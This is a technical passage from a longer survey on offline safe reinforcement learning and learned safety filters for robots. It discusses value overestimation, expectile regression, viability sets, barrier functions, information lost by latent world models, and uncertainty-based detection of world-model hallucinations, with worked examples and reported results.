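Suppose failure is unavoidable from s′, and ten untried actions there all have a true value of −0.2. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.46, so the highest estimate averages about +0.26. At least one of the ten actions looks safe about 95% of the time.

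A robot that kept practising would try the overrated action, fail, and lower its estimate of the action's value. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the error, and it spreads to the states that lead to s′. The minimum in the safety Bellman equation limits the error by keeping every target at or below the present margin, so states that have already failed keep their negative values. The error still affects states where failure is unavoidable but has not happened yet, which are the states the critic is needed to find. A fallback policy that maximises Q also chooses the overrated action.

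A world model predicts an outcome for every action, although the prediction may be wrong for actions missing from the recordings. Without a world model, training has to either avoid evaluating those actions or assign them low values.

### Expectile regression

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, took the first approach with a method called FISOR. It trains a second network, V(s), to approximate the highest Q among the recorded actions. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), this network minimises

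L is the average of w·u² over the recorded (s, a), where w = τ if u > 0 and w = 1 − τ if u < 0.

This is expectile regression. At τ = 0.5, V is the average of Q over the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among them. FISOR uses τ = 0.9, so the loss is nine times as large when V is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. In the discounted avoidance target, V(s′) replaces the maximum over next actions, so training never evaluates an untried action.

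When τ is below 1, V is still a weighted average of the recorded actions' values, which makes it pessimistic. Suppose a share p of the recorded actions in some state has the value +1 and the rest have −1. Minimising the loss gives a positive V only if p is greater than 1 − τ, which is 10% for FISOR. If 5% of the recorded actions led to a recovery, the critic would still rate the state as unsafe.

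The pessimism also accumulates over successive actions. Suppose a recovery takes two correct actions in a row, and each makes up 20% of the recorded actions in its state. Without discounting, V is about +0.38 before the second action. The best recorded choice before the first action is therefore worth only 0.38 instead of 1, and V there falls to about −0.04. The critic thus rates the starting state as unsafe, even though the recordings contain both correct actions. Raising τ reduces this effect but makes V depend on a few high estimates, so the critic can again overestimate the value of recorded actions.

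FISOR uses the critic to train a task policy rather than to filter one. The policy imitates recorded actions, but gives them different weights:

- in states with V ≥ 0, actions with negative Q get no weight, and the others get more weight the more reward they promise;
- in states with V < 0, reward is irrelevant, and actions get more weight the higher their Q.

The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. It can represent two good choices, such as swerving left or right, without averaging them into driving straight. At run time, it generates 16 actions and the system executes the one with the highest Q.

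Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 simulated tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe offline learning. It was the only method whose average cost stayed below the limit in every task. Its cost averaged 35%, 10% and 25% of the limit in the three groups of tasks, while plain imitation of the recordings averaged at least three times the limit. But staying below a limit falls short of FISOR's aim of preventing every violation. In one pushing task, its cost was about nine per episode, against a limit of 10. Some of the safety also came from doing very little, since the simulated swimmer had no violations but earned a normalised reward of −0.04.

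In further experiments, they replaced the safety critic with one that predicts total future cost, and the average reward over eight tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03. A safe state has a total cost of exactly zero, so a small approximation error is enough to make it look unsafe. In six other tasks, the average cost was 0.53 times the limit with the full method, 2.27 times with a simple Gaussian policy, and 4.09 times when they trained without the states rated as unsafe. The policy evidently enters such states often enough that it must be trained to leave them.

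### Sets instead of values

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the accumulating average by learning a sequence of sets. Their method, MoViL, works as follows:

1. Start with all states outside the failure set.
2. Label each recorded step 1 if it involves no violation and ends in the current set, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the share of recorded actions labelled 1 in each state, and remove states where this share is below 10%.
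4. Repeat with the smaller set until it hardly changes.

If a state survives k rounds, the logged data supports k more safe steps from it. The method uses no discount factor, so a distant failure counts as much as a near one. It also resets the labels to 0 or 1 in every round. In the two-step recovery above, both states would stay in the set because 20% is above the threshold each time.

If MoViL wrongly removes a state, that state never returns, and states that depended on it can be removed in later rounds. MoViL therefore keeps any recorded state in round k if at least k safe steps follow it in the same recording. When Wang and Zhang removed this protection, costs rose and rewards fell.

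The learned sets were compared with a numerical solution for a Dubins car that had to avoid an obstacle of radius 0.8 m. MoViL and FISOR were trained on the same 200,000 recorded steps, while a third method, FVI, was given the dynamics.

| Method | Unsafe states rated as safe | Safe states rated as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
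| FVI, known dynamics | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL was the most accurate overall, but FISOR made none of the errors that matter most for safety. The averaging in expectile regression is a more plausible explanation for FISOR's false alarms than discounting. Wang and Zhang point out that zero is not the exact boundary for FISOR's discounted values, but this cannot explain the false alarms because discounting makes avoidance values too high.

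The data were close to ideal because many recordings began near the obstacle and many steering commands were at their limits, so the hardest turns were well represented. MoViL needed only 20 to 23 rounds, equivalent to about two seconds of driving. A task where failure comes a minute after its cause would need many more rounds, and each round could wrongly remove states.

MoViL also filters actions, using two networks that estimate whether an action leads into the learned set. The filter accepts the proposed action if the lower estimate is at least 0.99. Otherwise, it compares the action with nine random variations and executes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost. On eight DSRL tasks, this filter reduced an imitation policy's average cost from close to the cost limit to 4% of the limit. However, all ten candidates come from the task policy's own distribution, so if the policy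 proposes driving straight, they may not include a hard swerve.

Expectile regression can also train a reach-avoid critic if V(s′) replaces the maximum over next actions in the discounted reach-avoid equation. Recorded runs are more informative here than in pure avoidance, where no finite run can prove that a state is safe. In a deterministic system, one run that reaches the target safely shows that the target can be reached safely from every state along it. The critic can also combine runs, such as one from A to B and another from B to the target. Overestimating an action's value is harmful here too, because it can make an unreachable target look reachable.

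### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

The other approach is to assign low safety values to whatever the data do not cover. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues did this in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023), using only safe demonstrations. They trained a control barrier function B, which is positive in states regarded as safe and limits how fast the robot may approach states where B is zero. The filter executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Computing the limit requires a dynamics model. They learned one from the same demonstrations, but used it to generate training examples only one step ahead.

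They produced unsafe examples in three steps:

1. Train an imitation model that estimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action in a given state.
2. Draw random actions in recorded states and keep those that the model considers very unlikely.
3. Predict the next state for each of these actions and label it unsafe.

Training then makes B positive on the demonstrations and negative on the generated states. This assumes the demonstrations never pass through a state from which failure is unavoidable. Castañeda and colleagues therefore recorded the driving data for one of their two tasks by hand.

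Both tasks were simulated and used only camera images. In the first, a robot driving through a room spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room without the filter and 0.3% with it. In the second, a car in a corridor spent 81.0% of the time against a wall without the filter and 1.6% with it. A simpler filter that rejected unlikely actions reduced the unfiltered rates to 2.5% and 8.8% at its strictest setting, and it changed the actions more. It did not account for where an action would lead, and it let the original action through when none of 200 alternatives passed.

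Unfamiliar states can be safe, and a filter trained to treat them as unsafe can keep a policy from reaching its goal. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) found this in a simple navigation task in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*. The recordings lay close together, so many of the generated "unsafe" states coincided with safe states from other recordings. An imitation policy reached its goal in 9.6% of runs with the resulting filter, compared with 96.2% without a filter.

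Their own method penalises unfamiliar states without labelling them. It starts from a barrier function trained on both safe and unsafe recordings and adds the loss

L_c = average over safe states of T · ln Σ exp( B(x′_v) / T ),

where x′_v is the predicted next state for a randomly drawn action v, and the sum runs over the sampled actions. This expression is a smooth version of the maximum, so it mainly lowers the highest values. If two sampled states have B = 0.7 and B = 0 and the temperature T is 0.7, the loss pushes the first down about 2.7 times as hard as the second. Other loss terms hold B up at recorded safe states. A sampled state close to them can stay positive, while one far from any recording has nothing to counter the penalty.

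The table compares this conservative barrier with two others, a plain one trained without the penalty and the in-distribution barrier. The first three rows give the share of image-based navigation runs with a collision, with 50 runs per entry. The last two rows give the average cost, as a multiple of the limit, for five task policies in each of two simulated locomotion tasks.

| Test | No filter | Plain barrier | In-distribution barrier | Conservative barrier |
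|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 36% | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 22% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Goal-seeking controller | not reported | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Swimmer | 1.49 | 2.34 | 5.10 | 0.59 |
| Hopper | 0.74 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.31 |

The conservative barrier did best in every row, and the two imitation policies still reached their goals in 86% and 94% of runs. However, even with no collisions in 50 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 6%.

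A learned filter can also be worse than none. The in-distribution barrier raised costs in both locomotion tasks, and the plain barrier raised them in one. When Tabbara and Sibai went further and labelled every sampled next state as unsafe, the swimmer's average cost rose from 1.49 to 6.92 times the limit, because nearby states then had contradictory labels, which blurred the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

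The conservative method needs safety labels for the recorded states. The method in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by learning from both labelled and unlabelled recordings.

### Missing failures and missing recoveries

A critic trained on recordings without failures overestimates safety, because every recorded margin is positive and so is every target built from recorded values. Expectile regression does not help, because all the recorded actions look harmless. The in-distribution barrier avoids this problem by generating negative examples, but their labels reflect how unfamiliar a state is, not whether a failure occurs there.

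Restricting the maximum to recorded actions excludes good untried actions along with bad ones, so the critic rates safe states as unsafe when the data contains no recoveries from them. In the earlier example, a Dubins car heading straight for the obstacle from 1.07 m away could just escape by turning hard. Suppose every recorded car either turned at 2 m or kept going and crashed. The best recorded action at 1.5 m then leads to a crash, so the critic rates that state as unsafe and the filter intervenes too early.

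One dataset can have both gaps. For instance, it may contain crashes on one side of an obstacle and only careful driving on the other. More recordings of the same kind would not fill either gap. Adding failures is often easy, since careless driving produces them. Late recoveries are harder to record because someone has to bring the machine to the edge of the unsafe set and then steer it back to safety. The latent safety filter avoided this difficulty for the bag of sweets by learning recoveries inside the world model.

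Wang and Zhang prove how much coverage is enough for their method in a deterministic system. Let C be a set of safe states in which the recorded behaviour stays, without a violation, with probability at least α at each step. Suppose the classifier's estimated shares are never more than ε₋ too low or ε₊ too high. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

where p_min is the threshold for keeping a state, the learned sets always contain C and shrink towards a set with no unsafe states. With p_min = 0.1 and α = 0.15, the estimates may be up to 0.05 too low and must be less than 0.1 too high.

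The condition fails wherever the data contains no safe way out, because α is zero there. If the data has no examples of leaving the safe set, the bound on ε₊ may also fail, because nothing trains the classifier to give low estimates. The error bounds must hold in every state still in the set, including states that no recording visits, so a designer cannot check them from the data.

### What held-out recordings cannot test

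A designer can test a critic by comparing its ratings with what happened in recordings kept out of training. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, evaluated filters this way on videos of simulated road accidents. They measured how reliably each filter ranked safe states and actions above unsafe ones. The best method learned a boundary between safe and unsafe actions without a dynamics model. Some filters that used only camera images performed nearly as well as filters given the true state, or better.

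These scores show whether a filter recognises danger in situations that other drivers got into, but not whether its replacement action would have prevented the accident. A recording contains only the outcome of the driver's action, so the rest of it no longer applies once the fallback policy does something else. A low training loss on held-out steps does not show whether the replacement would have worked either, because those steps also lack the untried actions.

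Recordings in which the driver happened to act like the fallback policy could help, but they are rare. In the head-on Dubins example, the car turned hard in the same direction for 14 steps before its margin stopped falling. A driver choosing at random among three actions at each step would produce that sequence about once in 4.8 million (3¹⁴) attempts. A critic can learn the manoeuvre by joining steps from different recordings, but testing the whole manoeuvre requires a single run that contains all of it.

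The filter also changes which states the robot visits. Tabbara and Sibai note that designers often assume they can run the filter, label the new recordings and retrain until the training data match what the robot encounters. Offline training rules this out. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore treats a learned fallback as the safest policy available but does not assume that it is safe.

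Choosing the settings raises the same problem. For the locomotion tasks, Tabbara and Sibai selected the penalty weight and the temperature separately for each of three trained models, and picked the best version saved during training. If they ranked the candidates by running the filters in the simulator, a designer with only logged data could not repeat the selection.

Even when a filter is tested in control, the results may hold only for the task policy used in the test. In navigation from images, the robot collided in 14% of runs when the in-distribution barrier filtered the imitation policy and in 80% when it filtered the goal-seeking controller, which steered the robot into different states and proposed different actions there.

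## Safety information that the latent state loses

Suppose a robot arm holds an opaque bottle above a plate. Tipping the bottle is harmless if it is empty and spills rice if it is full, but the camera images look the same in both cases. If the encoder maps both cases to the same latent state z, the critic gives them the same value and the filter makes the same decision, which is wrong in one of them. A better critic can't fix this, because its input doesn't include whether the bottle is full.

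The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to z. If the proposed action is safe from some states in a fiber and unsafe from others, the filter has to either accept it in all of them or refuse it in all of them. For an encoder with memory, the physical state in this definition includes earlier observations. A pan that has spent one minute on a hotplate and a pan that has spent ten minutes on one can then belong to different fibers even if they look alike.

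The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives three reasons why different situations end up with the same latent state. The observations may not contain the difference, the encoder may discard it, or the model may fail to combine what it observed at different times. No encoder can recover information that was never observed, so the first case calls for another sensor or more caution. Memory helps in the third case, but a remembered object may have moved since the robot last saw it. The survey also warns that a feature can be irrelevant to the reward and still matter for safety.

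### What a camera shows too late or not at all

In a classical filter, a designer can include temperature as a state variable, and an estimator can then quantify the uncertainty in its value. A learned world model may not represent temperature, in which case it can't quantify that uncertainty. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied two forms of this problem on a real robot arm.

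An estimation gap exists when the observations do not show whether the robot has already failed. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Wax above 72 °C counted as a failure, and the failure labels came from an infrared camera. Using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan, they trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. They then trained a latent safety filter in each model. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate. The filter with infrared input lifted it in all 20 trials, but the colour-only filter lifted it in three.

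In the other 17 trials, the colour-only fallback policy left the pan where it was. In rollouts, the colour-only world model sometimes predicted that the wax would overheat even if the arm lifted the pan, which may explain why the policy didn't lift it. If the model predicts failure for both lifting and waiting, their values hardly differ, so training gives the fallback policy little signal to lift.

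In a simulated version, a vehicle heated up while it was on a hot disc but looked burnt in colour images only after leaving it. The colour-only fallback policy stopped the vehicle on the disc, where it overheated without looking burnt. With infrared images, the fallback policy accelerated off the disc. The failure labels came from the true heat in both cases, so poor labelling doesn't explain the difference.

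A prediction gap exists when the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened but cannot foresee it. Kim and colleagues studied this gap with the opaque bottle, using 650 recordings of pouring and tilting. The bottle was empty in half of them, and more than five visible spilled grains counted as a failure. They then ran a policy that tipped a full bottle 50 times. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a failure probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger did so only once.

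### Two diagnostics

To find estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measure how much an image reveals about the safety label. Let Y be the label and X the image. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the image, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The share of the uncertainty that the image removes is

( H(Y) − H(Y | X) ) / H(Y).

A value of 0 means the image contains no information about the label, and 1 means it fully determines the label. The estimate uses the average log loss of a linear classifier, trained on the encoded image, in place of H(Y | X). Apart from sampling error, this can only underestimate the information, because a better classifier might find more.

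Accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. If 10% of images show a failure, a classifier that labels every image "safe" is 90% accurate but removes none of the uncertainty about which ones do.

| Input | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.22 | 87% | 0.96 | 99% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.80 | 97% | 0.22 | 84% |
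| Both | 0.85 | 98% | 0.97 | 99% |

The wax results come from 40 recordings, of which only about four were left for evaluation. The measure tests one encoded observation at a time, so it misses anything the world model could infer from how long the pan has been heating.

For the rice, the colour image reveals nearly everything about the present label, so this measure does not detect the prediction gap. The second diagnostic gives the world model three steps of a held-out recording, lets it predict the rest of a 16-step sequence from the recorded actions alone, and compares the predicted safety labels with the real ones. On the rice task, the F1 scores were close, at 0.988 without touch and 0.991 with it, because most recorded moments are easy to predict and an average over all of them hides the difficult ones. On the samples where the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right 75%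 of the time and the colour-only model 25%.

### Extra sensors during training, and the price in caution

A robot may not be able to carry an infrared camera at work even if one is available in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues therefore trained another world model that receives only colour images but must reconstruct both colour and infrared images. This training cannot add information to a colour image, and the share of uncertainty removed stayed low, at 0.15. But the model predicted the consequences of actions better than the model trained only on colour images, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.90. The model with infrared input scored 0.99.

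The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but a filter that lifted every pan immediately would do the same, so the temperature at which it intervened is more informative. This temperature, converted linearly from the infrared pixel values, averaged about 71 °C with infrared input (standard deviation about 1.5 °C) and 67 °C without it (about 4 °C). Training with infrared images evidently taught the fallback policy to lift the pan, but the filter's timing was still imprecise.

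*PIGDreamer* (2025) also uses extra information only during training, to learn a policy under safety constraints. Its critics receive the true state, while the policy learns from partial observations. Only the policy and its own world model run on the deployed system. A safety filter can't use this division directly because it needs its critic at run time.

To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues made the filter more cautious without changing the world model. The filter accepted a planned action sequence only if the predicted failure probability stayed below a threshold, and otherwise stopped the arm. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, with a tolerated miss rate of 12%. This gave thresholds of 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

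| Filter | Full bottle: poured | Empty bottle: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs. Both filters spilled equally often, close to the chosen rate, but the colour-only filter refused 82% of the harmless pours. It let through about the same share of full and empty bottles, as expected, since it cannot tell them apart. Calibration can therefore reduce its spills only by making it refuse more pours of both kinds.

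Seo and Bajcsy's worst-case training also covers hidden factors, such as an object's mass. In their safety-filter experiments on a real robot arm, it cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

### A hidden variable that no monitor can detect

With the bottle, caution at least works, since a filter can treat every bottle as full. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which no function of the latent state can serve as a cautious estimate of the true margin. It has two state variables and an action u:

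dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂

dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. The true margin is ℓ = 1 − x₁ − k·x₂, where k > 0. Mootz and colleagues set c = 0, so that x₂ has no effect on x₁, and a < 0, so that x₂ grows by itself.

Take a = −1 and k = 0.5, and suppose that the controller always chooses u = 0. Two runs start with x₁ = 0:

- In the first run, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there. The margin is +1 forever.
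- In the second run, x₂ starts at 0.1 and equals 0.1·eᵗ after t seconds. The margin is 1 − 0.05·eᵗ, which turns negative after about three seconds and keeps falling.

In both runs, z and u are 0 throughout. The latent model dz/dt = u is exactly right, so it predicts later latent states with zero error. A monitor that receives the full history of latent states and actions gets identical input from both runs, so it must give the same output. Conformal calibration on latent scores can't distinguish the runs either. Telling them apart requires a different encoder or another source of information about x₂.

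Three conditions together produce this result, and dropping any one of them changes it:

1. *x₂ never affects the latent state.* If c were not zero, x₂ would influence how z moves, and a monitor could recover it as x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. A weak influence makes this unreliable, however. With c = 0.01, the formula multiplies any error in the measured dz/dt by 100.
2. *x₂ is unstable.* If a is positive and x₁ stays within limits, so does x₂, and a fixed safety buffer covers the worst case. The buffer may have to be large. With b = 1, k = 0.5 and x₁ held at 0.5, a filter that ignores x₂ computes a margin of +0.5. The true margin settles at 0 if a = 0.5 and at −0.5 if a = 0.25.
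3. *The margin falls without limit as x₂ grows.* If the harm levels off, as with ℓ = 1 − x₁ − k·tanh(x₂), the hidden variable can never lower the margin by more than k, because tanh never exceeds 1. Keeping x₁ at or below 1 − k is then safe whatever x₂ does.

The bottle does not meet the second and third conditions, because the hidden rice does not multiply and a full bottle is the worst case.

Mootz and colleagues also give a mechanical example, a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track that extends two metres to each side. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In a frictionless model, the cart's position and speed do not affect the pole, so a controller can balance the pole from this latent state alone. In two simulated runs with identical latent states and actions, the cart left the track at opposite ends, once after 9.0 seconds and once after 1.8.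 The cart's position drifts instead of growing exponentially, but it is still unbounded.

The fiber defect is the largest drop in the true margin from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state in the same fiber. Mootz and colleagues take a safety buffer for model error from *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) and add the fiber defect to it.

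An experiment with 60 small encoders for the cart and pole tested whether prediction error reveals the problem. Half had an extra loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. The latent model's prediction error averaged 1.29 with the extra loss and 0.96 without it, so the encoders that kept the position looked slightly worse by this measure. The median estimate of the fiber defect, however, was 0.03 with the extra loss and 0.80 without it. On this track, a drop of 0.80 in the margin corresponds to 1.6 metres of cart position.

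The experiment shows that a small prediction error is no evidence that an encoder has kept the information that matters for safety. It does not show that a large defect leads to failures, because the encoders received the exact state instead of images, and the learned controller kept the cart on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders.

### Why training lets an encoder discard it

A world model trained to predict the encoding of the next image could minimize its prediction loss by mapping every image to the same constant, so training adds a second loss that keeps the latent states spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that both losses can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction of the system.

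In the proof, the unstable variables do not affect how the stable ones evolve. An encoder that keeps only the stable variables can therefore predict its next latent state perfectly, and rescaling them gives whatever spread the second loss requires. But a controller that acts on latent states can stabilise a linear system only if every unstable direction affects those states.

Toso and colleagues propose an inverse-dynamics loss, which requires another network to recover the actions taken during a short window from the latent states at its start and end. In a linear system with varied enough actions, the network can recover them perfectly only if the encoder keeps every state direction that the actions can reach within the window. On a simulated cart with a pole, a linear feedback controller computed from the latent model succeeded in all ten trials with this loss and in none with the standard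 losses. However, planners that searched over imagined rollouts succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the standard losses, so those encoders had evidently kept enough information about the pole, although the linear controller could not use it.

The theorem's guarantee that the latent state retains information applies only to things the robot's actions can move. It does not cover an obstacle that never moves, and omitting such an obstacle from every latent state does not increase prediction error.

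### Measuring the overlap

The fiber defect depends on the true state, which is unavailable for a bag of sweets. In their paper on measuring conservatism, Mootz and colleagues instead use recorded transitions labeled safe or unsafe. They group similar latent states into clusters and similar actions into bins, because two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state. A cell contains all transitions that share a cluster and a bin.

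The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe transition. Here is an example with four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions | Safe transitions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The overlap is 50/100 = 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe transition must refuse cells B, C and D, which contain half of the safe transitions. Refusing only these cells is enough, so the overlap is the smallest fraction of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

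The example also shows how sensitive the overlap is. Accepting cell B would let through one unsafe transition in 50 and lower the refusals from 50% to 20%. Finer clusters might split B into one cell with 28 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, and another with two safe and one unsafe, which would lower the overlap to 0.22. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells, but a single value is not very informative.

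### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of producing a filter's latent state. In a simulated U-shaped maze, a planner pushed a ball towards a goal past a randomly placed block. The encoders received a camera image and the ball's position and velocity, but the block was visible only in the image. An action was unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during five pushes or the braking that followed.

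The first filter used the latent state of the planner's world model, which was trained without safety labels. The second used a world model that was also trained to predict the labels. The third had a separate encoder, trained on the safety labels and on how long the ball needs to brake, while the planner kept its original world model. All three filters braked when they rejected an action, and conformal calibration set each to miss 2% of unsafe actions. The table gives shares between 0 and 1. The goal figures count only episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal.

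| Input to the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Planner's latent state | 0.96–0.97 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Jointly trained latent state | 0.94–0.96 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
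| Exact state | – | 0.26 | – | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts. With the other two filters, braking left the ball short of the goal in most episodes. They had fewer wall contacts partly because the ball had stopped moving.

All three filters met the 2% target across all unsafe actions, within sampling error, but the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The overall result hid this failure because most unsafe actions involved a wall, and the ball's position and velocity help to predict those.

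A further test confirmed that the planner's latent state had lost information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same action, but moved the block so that the action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter separated 10% of the pairs when it used the jointly trained latent state, and 86% when it used the separate encoder. The planner's world model had been trained with an inverse-dynamics loss, which does little to make an encoder retain information about a block that the pushes cannot move.

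Overlap alone does not predict how many safe actions a filter refuses. The filters refused far fewer safe actions than their overlap would suggest because they could miss 2% of unsafe actions and make different decisions within a cell. The filter with the exact state refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder, even though the exact state loses no information. Refusals evidently also depend on how easily a small classifier can use the information, not only on whether it is present.

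The separate encoder had the least overlap at each number of clusters tried, although the amount of overlap varied. With 200 clusters instead of 100, the overlap was 0.84–0.86 for the planner's latent state, 0.78–0.81 for the jointly trained one and 0.37 for the separate encoder. With 50, the jointly trained latent state had no less overlap than the planner's.

The three designs also differed in ways other than where the labels entered. The separate encoder had a different network architecture, and in the runs with the planner, its filter used the classifier trained with it. Mootz and colleagues trained the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each. They also fixed the safety loss weight at one in joint training, and a larger weight might have preserved information about the block. The results come from one environment and one world model. Because a separate encoder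 works from the same images as the planner, it could recover a visible block but not the contents of an opaque bottle.

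## Guarding against wrong predictions by the world model

The latent dynamics can be wrong even when the encoder keeps all the information that matters for safety. A world model learns from a limited set of recordings. When a rollout reaches situations that the recordings don't cover, the model may predict a scene that looks normal but could not follow from the previous one. Researchers call this a hallucination.

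*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model's wrong predictions can defeat a safety filter. In its example, a Dubins car must avoid a round obstacle and a rectangular region, but none of the recorded trajectories enters the rectangle. When the world model simulates the car driving into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe place. The simulated rollout therefore contains no failure, and the critic learns that the rectangle is safe.

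Training also makes such errors more harmful, because the fallback policy learns to choose actions with high values. When the car is trapped between the obstacle and the rectangle, the imaginary jump gets a high value because it would let the car escape.

### Why a familiar-looking prediction proves little

A useful check on a predicted latent state has to consider the state before the step and the action taken. Checking only whether the predicted state resembles those in the recordings would miss this error, because the car has reappeared somewhere that recorded cars often went. The error is in the transition, since no real car could get there in one step.

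Seo and colleagues tested this on a Dubins car whose training data contained no failures. They trained filters that treated anything unfamiliar as a failure. The critic rated 43.8% of unsafe states as safe when the check for unfamiliarity used only the latent state, but 12.3% when the check also used the action.

### Measuring disagreement between predictors

UNISafe uses an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. They learn to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions may differ elsewhere, so disagreement can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

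Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, whose spread represents randomness that more data would not remove. UNISafe separates this randomness from disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

u = H( (f₁ + … + f_K) / K ) − ( H(f₁) + … + H(f_K) ) / K.

Here f₁ to f_K are the K predicted distributions, and H(p) = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz is an entropy, which is larger the more spread out p is. The first term is the entropy of all the predictions pooled, and the second is the average of their individual entropies. If all the networks predict the same distribution, the two terms cancel, however wide that distribution is.

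For two predictors of a single number, with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the formula becomes

u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))).

| Predicted positions | Standard deviation of each | u |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m and 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| 1.0 m and 1.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.02 |
| 1.0 m and 1.2 m | 0.05 m | 0.67 |

The predictions in the last two rows are equally far apart, so the variance of their means is the same. The divergence is much larger in the last row because both predicted distributions are narrow. A weakness of u is therefore that it stays low if all the networks predict a very wide distribution where data is missing.

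A threshold for u is hard to choose by intuition because small differences add up across a latent state. Two predictors that differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation in each of 544 variables have u = 0.69, almost the maximum of ln 2 for two equally wide predictions.

### What the threshold guarantees

UNISafe flags a transition as unfamiliar if u exceeds a threshold ε, which it sets by conformal calibration. Consecutive steps are too closely related to count as exchangeable, so the calibration uses whole recordings. For a robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues held out 30 recordings and proceeded as follows:

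1. For each recording, find the level that 90% of its values of u do not exceed.
2. Sort the 30 levels and use the 28th smallest as ε.

If a new recording is exchangeable with these 30, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its transitions stay at or below ε. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but fairly loosely, since a recording at 15 steps per second could meet the guarantee while averaging 1.5 false alarms per second.

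The guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar transitions the filter catches. If all the networks in the ensemble were identical, u and ε would both be zero and the filter would never flag anything, yet the guarantee would still hold. Bounding the miss rate would require a representative sample of unfamiliar transitions, which the designer does not have.

Seo and colleagues argue that a flagged transition can reliably be classed as unfamiliar because familiar ones rarely exceed the threshold. The reliability of a flag also depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are. Suppose a robot meets 100 familiar transitions for every unfamiliar one, and the filter flags 5% of the familiar ones. Even if it catches every unfamiliar transition, five out of six flagged transitions are familiar.

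The guarantee also applies only to trajectories like those in the recordings. During training, the fallback policy chooses its own actions, so its imagined rollouts may not resemble the recorded trajectories.

### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

UNISafe replaces the failure margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

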